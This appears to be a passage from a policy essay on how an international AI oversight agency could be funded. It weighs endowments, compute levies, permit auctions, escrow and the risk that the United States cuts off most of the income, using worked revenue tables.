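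Donors to an endowment have most of their influence before they give. Once the gift is irrevocable, they can't threaten to withdraw it, though they keep some leverage if the agency hopes for a second gift, as Meta's Oversight Board must. An endowment is therefore one of the less risky ways to take money from AI companies. The agency should not invest it in their shares, because its income would then rise and fall with the companies it inspects. The agency would also be wise to keep the money in more than one country, since a government willing to sanction judges could freeze its account.

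## Levies on computing power to finance AI oversight

An AI agency could rely less on dues and gifts if it received money from a levy on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute is expensive, fills large buildings and belongs mostly to a few companies, so it looks easier to tax than most digital activity. The idea of taxing it spread quickly in the United States in 2026. That spring, the economist Anton Korinek told the Wall Street Journal that half a year earlier people had heard of it "only in very select circles" (quoted in Albrecht, 2026, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*). But most proposals to tax AI would direct the money to workers, communities or households, and hardly any would fund an international body to check AI companies.

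### What the proposed AI taxes would pay for

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, that would impose an "excise tax" on AI activity, paid in shares. A company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would issue new shares until the Treasury owned half of it, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) calls this a one-time tax, but a company would owe more shares whenever it later issued shares to anyone else. The bill uses computing power only to help decide which companies it covers, such as developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations.

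The proceeds would fund services such as health care and housing, as well as payments to Americans. Congress could spend about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, but it could not make the fund sell shares, so there might be little cash until the companies paid dividends. A commission whose goals include public safety would vote the shares and put directors on the companies' boards. This would give the government some oversight, but it would lose money whenever its own regulators made a finding that hurt the share price. A critic quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* warns that a government can't regulate AI companies neutrally while owning part of them.

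Other American plans would also spend the money elsewhere. Representative Greg Casar's bill would link the tax rate to unemployment and pay for jobs programmes, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. Gordon and Patel report in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that Senator Ron Wyden's proposed excise tax on data centres would help the communities and workers affected by the centres. Senator Mark Kelly wants AI companies to contribute to a fund for workers, but Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported that he had not specified the amount or whether it would be a tax.

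The UN Secretary-General's report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposes a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, to help countries with little AI capacity obtain skills, data and computing power. The proposal doesn't concern oversight. Governments and philanthropies would give most of the money, and large technology platforms could add 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion from the platforms would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower rate.

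The report compares this with an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But passengers have to pay that charge, while the platforms could stop donating at any time. Donors would also sit on the fund's steering committee. That arrangement may be tolerable in a fund that buys computers and training, but it would be a bad model for one that pays inspectors.

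A few proposals would raise money for oversight. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists funding oversight as one of three reasons to tax AI, alongside discouraging harm and redistributing gains. It notes that Congress provided at most $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 fiscal year. It also warns that tax revenue may never reach an overseer unless a law reserves it for that purpose. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pool money for outside evaluations, and Curl proposes that an international agency charge companies for audits.

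Plans to fund an international oversight body with a compute levy are rare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency backed by a registry of advanced chips and by usage reports from data centres. *Keep the Future Human* describes hardware that would report computation directly to an international agency. Both systems are meant to control dangerous training runs, but they would also produce the measurements needed to charge a levy.

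### Auctioning permits for large training runs

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) comes closest to proposing an international compute levy. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and auction tradable permits to use it. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and a developer with a poor rating would need more permits for the same computation. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating. The proceeds could pay for audits, evaluation and safety work in countries that lack them. The paper gives no price or revenue estimate and doesn't name a body to run the auctions.

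If the cap is 10^28 FLOP a year and permits sell for $1 per 10^20 FLOP, the auctions raise $100 million a year. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.) Permits for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP cost the developer $5 million at a neutral rating, $4 million if good safeguards cut the requirement by a fifth, and $6 million if poor ones raise it by a fifth.

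A poor rating would cost a developer $2 million more than a good one, ten times what Curl assumes an audit would cost. Developers that could choose their evaluators would therefore have a strong reason to seek lenient ones, as factories in Gujarat did. An agency that kept the auction money would be tempted to favor harsh ones, because poor ratings would raise demand for permits and their price. Evaluators should therefore not depend on either the developers or the auction proceeds.

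Auction income would also be hard to predict. Christoph notes that prices in the European Union's carbon market crashed in its early years because regulators had issued too many permits, and a similar collapse ruined the Adaptation Fund's income from carbon credits. A minimum price would help, unless developers stopped buying permits.

### Four things a levy could measure

An ordinary levy needs no auction, only a rate and a measured base. Each base has a different weak point.

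| Base | Who measures it | Who pays first | Who probably bears the cost | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers and customs offices | Chip buyers | Cloud customers and chip makers | Make chips in-house, smuggle them or keep old ones longer |
| Data-centre capacity | Electricity companies and inspectors | Data-centre operators | Companies that rent the computers, then their customers | Build elsewhere or split a site into small ones |
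| Training computation | Developers, checked against cloud records | Developers | Developers' investors and customers | Under-report, or split a training run |
| Cloud revenue | Cloud companies' accountants | Cloud companies or their customers | Mostly users of AI | Own the data centre instead of renting |

Every entry in the fourth column is a guess. A company can pass a charge on to its customers only if they can't easily buy from someone who doesn't pay it. If chips are scarce and buyers already pay as much as they are willing to, a chip maker may have to absorb part of the levy.

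A levy on chips would be easy to collect because few companies make them. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear equipment under export control. But some companies design chips for their own use, so the levy would have to cover chips made as well as chips sold. It would also not cover chips already installed, and the agency would collect only once on each chip, even though it might need to monitor that chip for years.

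Data-centre capacity is harder to hide, since a large site needs a large electricity connection. Faivre and Cen point out that a charge on data centres' electricity covers both the training and everyday use of AI, including in buildings that AI companies own. But it also covers computers that have nothing to do with AI, such as those that store photographs. A size threshold would spare small sites but encourage companies to build just below it. The Senate bill addresses this by counting neighbouring sites with the same owner as one.

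Training computation is closest to what an inspector worries about, but it is the hardest to verify. Cloud companies record how long customers use their chips, and Christoph takes this as evidence that compute is easy to count. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which focuses on the technology, concludes that metering on the chips themselves does not yet exist at the standard governance would require. Belfield describes one possible check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

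Cloud revenue already appears in company accounts, but a company that builds its own data centre buys no cloud services. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing internal use as well. Internal use has no market price, so the charge would have to be a fixed sum per hour or other unit of use.

A related idea is to tax tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on customers' token bills, with cloud companies checking the counts. They rate this tax as highly auditable, which seems generous because two of their three methods of checking are unsolved research problems and the third requires inside access to the models. Their aim is also to replace taxes lost when AI displaces workers, and the surcharge would not cover the training that an oversight agency would most want to examine. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*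 (2026) objects that a token is an accounting unit, not a measure of value, and mentions an alternative levy of about 3 per cent on revenue from models. At that rate, raising $200 million would require about $6.7 billion of revenue.

Computing capacity looks like the best base for a levy to fund an oversight agency. It is a less precise measure than training computation, but the agency could check it from outside without knowing what anyone was computing.

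### What a small levy would raise

The table compares the revenue each charge would raise with the $200 million annual cost of the hypothetical agency in the earlier stress test.

| Charge | Assumed base | Income | Share of $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per cent of investment | $725 billion | $362.5 million | 181% |
| 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour | 415 billion kilowatt-hours | $207.5 million | 104% |
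| $20 per advanced chip | 10 million chips | $200 million | 100% |
| $1 per 10^20 FLOP | One run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $5 million | 2.5% |
| $200,000 per audit | 45 companies | $9 million | 4.5% |

The investment figure is what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported after their first-quarter results. Actual spending may differ, and the figure includes things other than AI computers and leaves out every other company. If only half of it counted as AI infrastructure, the levy would raise $181 million, slightly less than the agency needs. The same four companies invested $410 billion the year before, so the same rate would have raised $205 million. An agency can't sensibly hire inspectors on an income that grows by 77 per cent in one year and might shrink in the next.

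Christoph cites the International Energy Agency for the electricity figure, which covers all the world's data centres in 2024. Their electricity use could more than double by 2030. The number of chips is an illustration, but it isn't absurd. Belfield thinks a single data centre for the largest training run possible in 2030 might hold tens of millions of today's chips.

A fixed charge on training computation would be the most erratic:

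| Training run | FLOP | Charge at $1 per 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 × 10^21 | $20 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | $200,000 |
| The run in the table above | 5 × 10^26 | $5 million |
| Largest run possible by 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | $2 billion |

The sizes of GPT-2, GPT-4 and the 2030 run come from Belfield, and the 2030 figure is a projection that assumes investment keeps growing. At this rate, the agency would need the levy from 40 runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year to cover its costs, but the levy from one run of the size projected for 2030 would fund ten years of its work.

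Curl's audit fees would cover less than a twentieth of the agency's budget. To cover all of it, each of his 45 companies would have to pay $4.4 million. There may be fewer companies to charge, because Belfield expects international oversight of the most advanced models to concern only five to ten. If ten companies shared the budget, each would pay $20 million, which is closer to a levy than to the price of an audit.

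The European Commission's platform fee and the oil levy avoid most of these swings by setting the budget first and then dividing it among the payers. An AI agency could do the same. To collect $200 million a year from the four companies, it would have charged about 0.049 per cent of their investment in 2025 and 0.028 per cent in 2026.

### One government could stop most of the income

About three quarters of leading AI compute is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China. If an agency relied on each state to collect the levy on its own territory, it would depend far more on the United States than the UN does. The table assumes the earlier reserve of $100 million, a budget fixed at $200 million and no cuts in spending.

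| What stops | Missing each year | Reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| American dues at the UN's rate of 22 per cent | $44 million | 27 months |
| The compute levy from the United States | $150 million | 8 months |
| The compute levy from the United States and China | $180 million | Less than 7 months |
| A levy on the four companies' investment | $200 million | 6 months |

The last row is the worst case because all four companies are American. A levy based on where companies have their headquarters would give one government power over all the income, even if many of the data centres were abroad. A levy based on where the data centres are would be a little safer.

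A cap on each country's share, like the UN's, works badly when computing power is so concentrated. If no country's companies could supply more than a quarter of the agency's money, American and Chinese companies would pay $50 million each, and companies in the rest of the world, with 10 per cent of the compute, would pay the other $100 million. For the same amount of compute, a French or Japanese company would pay 15 times as much as an American one. Few governments would agree to that, and those that did would soon lose data centres to the United States.

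### Who should collect the money

The agency could send invoices directly to data-centre operators, as the oil-spill funds do with oil receivers, so that no finance ministry could withhold the money. To stop the payments, a hostile government would have to repeal the law requiring its companies to pay, or forbid them to pay, which is usually slower and more visible than leaving a bill unpaid.

It might not be slow enough in the United States, though. Faivre and Cen see it as an advantage that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, whereas most other laws need more support in the Senate. But Congress can repeal a tax with a simple majority too.

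Direct invoices also make the agency dependent on the companies, because there are far fewer AI companies than oil receivers. If five companies shared the agency's bill equally, each would supply 20 per cent of its budget, nearly the share of the UN budget that the United States owes. The companies would have no right to stop paying, but a dispute with one of them could still leave the agency without a fifth of its budget until the courts ruled.

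Chip makers could instead add the levy to the price of each chip and send the money to the agency. Collection would involve only a few accounts, and the companies under inspection would have no separate bill that they could refuse to pay. But this levy would also depend on governments. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American, so the US government could order it to stop collecting. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, but Taiwan is not a UN member and would need a special arrangement to take part in a treaty. Taiwan also relies on the United States for arms and would be reluctant to defy Washington over an AI agency. China is building its own chip industry, which would have to collect the same levy for the system to be fair.

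An escrow account would also protect the agency against a sudden loss of money during the year. Companies would pay a year ahead to a trustee, who would release the money to the agency on fixed dates. A company that disliked a finding could not reclaim its payment. If American companies stopped paying, the others would still supply $50 million a year. The $200 million in escrow would cover the remaining gap for 16 months, and the $100 million reserve would cover it for another eight.

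This is a larger reserve with stricter rules, and companies would notice the cost of building it. At 4 per cent interest, tying up $200 million would cost them $8 million a year. It would be safer for the trustee to release the money automatically than to require a request from the agency's director. A hostile director could cut off the agency's funding by refusing to make the request, as the head of the American consumer bureau tried to do.

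The methods can be combined. Direct invoices paid a year ahead into escrow would protect the agency from late payment and give it two years to respond if the United States withdrew, but they would not replace the American money after that.

### Would the agency profit from more AI?

Gordon and Patel argue that a tax on AI cannot both sharply reduce AI use and raise a lot of money. But they are discussing taxes meant to help displaced workers or reduce the national debt, purposes that require far more money than an inspectorate does. A levy could fund the agency even if it were too small to reduce AI use.

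But a fixed-rate levy would give the agency a conflict of interest, because its income would rise with the activity it oversees. If its scientists recommended a pause in training, they would also be recommending a cut in their own budget. The International Seabed Authority faces a similar conflict over mining royalties.

Dividing a fixed budget among the payers removes most of this conflict, because the agency receives the same amount whether compute doubles or halves. It also answers the objection that more efficient methods will shrink the levy's base. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a developer that learns to produce the same output with half the computation. Under a fixed charge per FLOP, its bill also halves, although its model is no less capable and probably no easier to test. If the agency instead divides a fixed budget and every developer becomes more efficient at the same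 rate, each bill stays the same.

A levy based on training computation would still cause problems during a pause in training. If companies cut their large training runs by 90 per cent, the agency would have to charge the remaining runs ten times as much per FLOP to raise the same amount, just when it had the most work to do verifying that the others had stopped. If the levy were based on capacity, data centre owners would still owe the money during a pause. A company that had lost revenue in the pause might struggle to pay, which is one more reason to collect a year ahead.

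Members could freeze a fixed budget while AI companies grew. One compromise is to adjust the budget for inflation and the number of models that need testing, and let members change it only by a large majority.

### Would companies leave or demand a say?

Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, writes that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that a domestic AI tax would favour untaxed foreign models and that governments would need a surveillance apparatus to enforce it. These objections are reasonable against a tax of 10 or 20 per cent, but much weaker against a levy that only has to raise $200 million.

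Belfield estimates that the data centre for the largest training run in 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Running constantly, it would use 43.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour, the levy would come to $21.9 million a year, or about 0.02 per cent of a $100 billion investment. The price of electricity, the speed of getting permits and the supply of engineers would matter far more to the data centre's owner.

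A company might still leave to escape the inspections that the levy pays for, but it would have the same reason to leave if the inspections were funded another way. Charging companies where they sell AI services, as Irwin and colleagues propose for tokens, would make leaving less useful. The charge would not apply to a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, a problem that Irwin and colleagues acknowledge is unsolved.

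Luckey's worry about surveillance is harder to dismiss. Christoph also lists government surveillance of private innovation among the risks of his own plan. A levy on training computation would require detailed records of what companies do with their chips, while a levy on capacity could be assessed with little more than a site visit and a check of the electricity connection. The agency might still want the detailed records for its inspections, but it wouldn't need them to calculate what a company owes.

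Companies that pay may also feel entitled to influence what the agency does. Drug companies already help negotiate both the FDA's fees and its performance targets. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to lobby for narrow tax bases, exemptions and convenient ways of reporting, and they cite research that links corporate lobbying to lower effective tax rates. A company has a weaker moral claim to influence when it pays a compulsory levy than when it makes a gift, but it may well lobby harder because it can't refuse to pay.

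Companies that pay the levy could see how the agency calculated their share, comment on the method and challenge a bill in court, as Meta and TikTok have done in Europe. But they should not sit on the committee that approves the agency's budget or decide which models it tests.

### What if the main host states refuse?

The United States opposed even a UN panel with no power over companies, so it seems unlikely to let an international agency charge them. Irwin and colleagues think the United States and China could veto an AI tax proposed by smaller countries. They point to the digital services taxes that several European countries imposed on large technology companies, many of them American. The United States threatened those countries with tariffs, as it later did with governments that supported the charge on shipping emissions.

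To encourage reluctant states to join, Belfield's plan would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. This could be very persuasive for a country that needs foreign chips, but it would do little to bring in the United States, which controls much of the supply together with its allies.

Irwin and colleagues propose that willing countries go ahead together, starting with a group such as the European Union. They note that the EU adopted its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. The EU already collects its platform fee from American companies, which want access to its market. A coalition could similarly charge AI companies to sell in its market, and $200 million would be a small price for that access. The coalition would still risk tariffs, and members that export a lot to the United States might drop out first.

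Such a coalition could probably raise enough money, and if the companies paid the agency directly, no single finance ministry would control the funds. Its members could also refuse to let a company sell a model until inspectors had tested it. But they could not send anyone into a data centre in Texas or stop a company from training a dangerous model there and using it at home.
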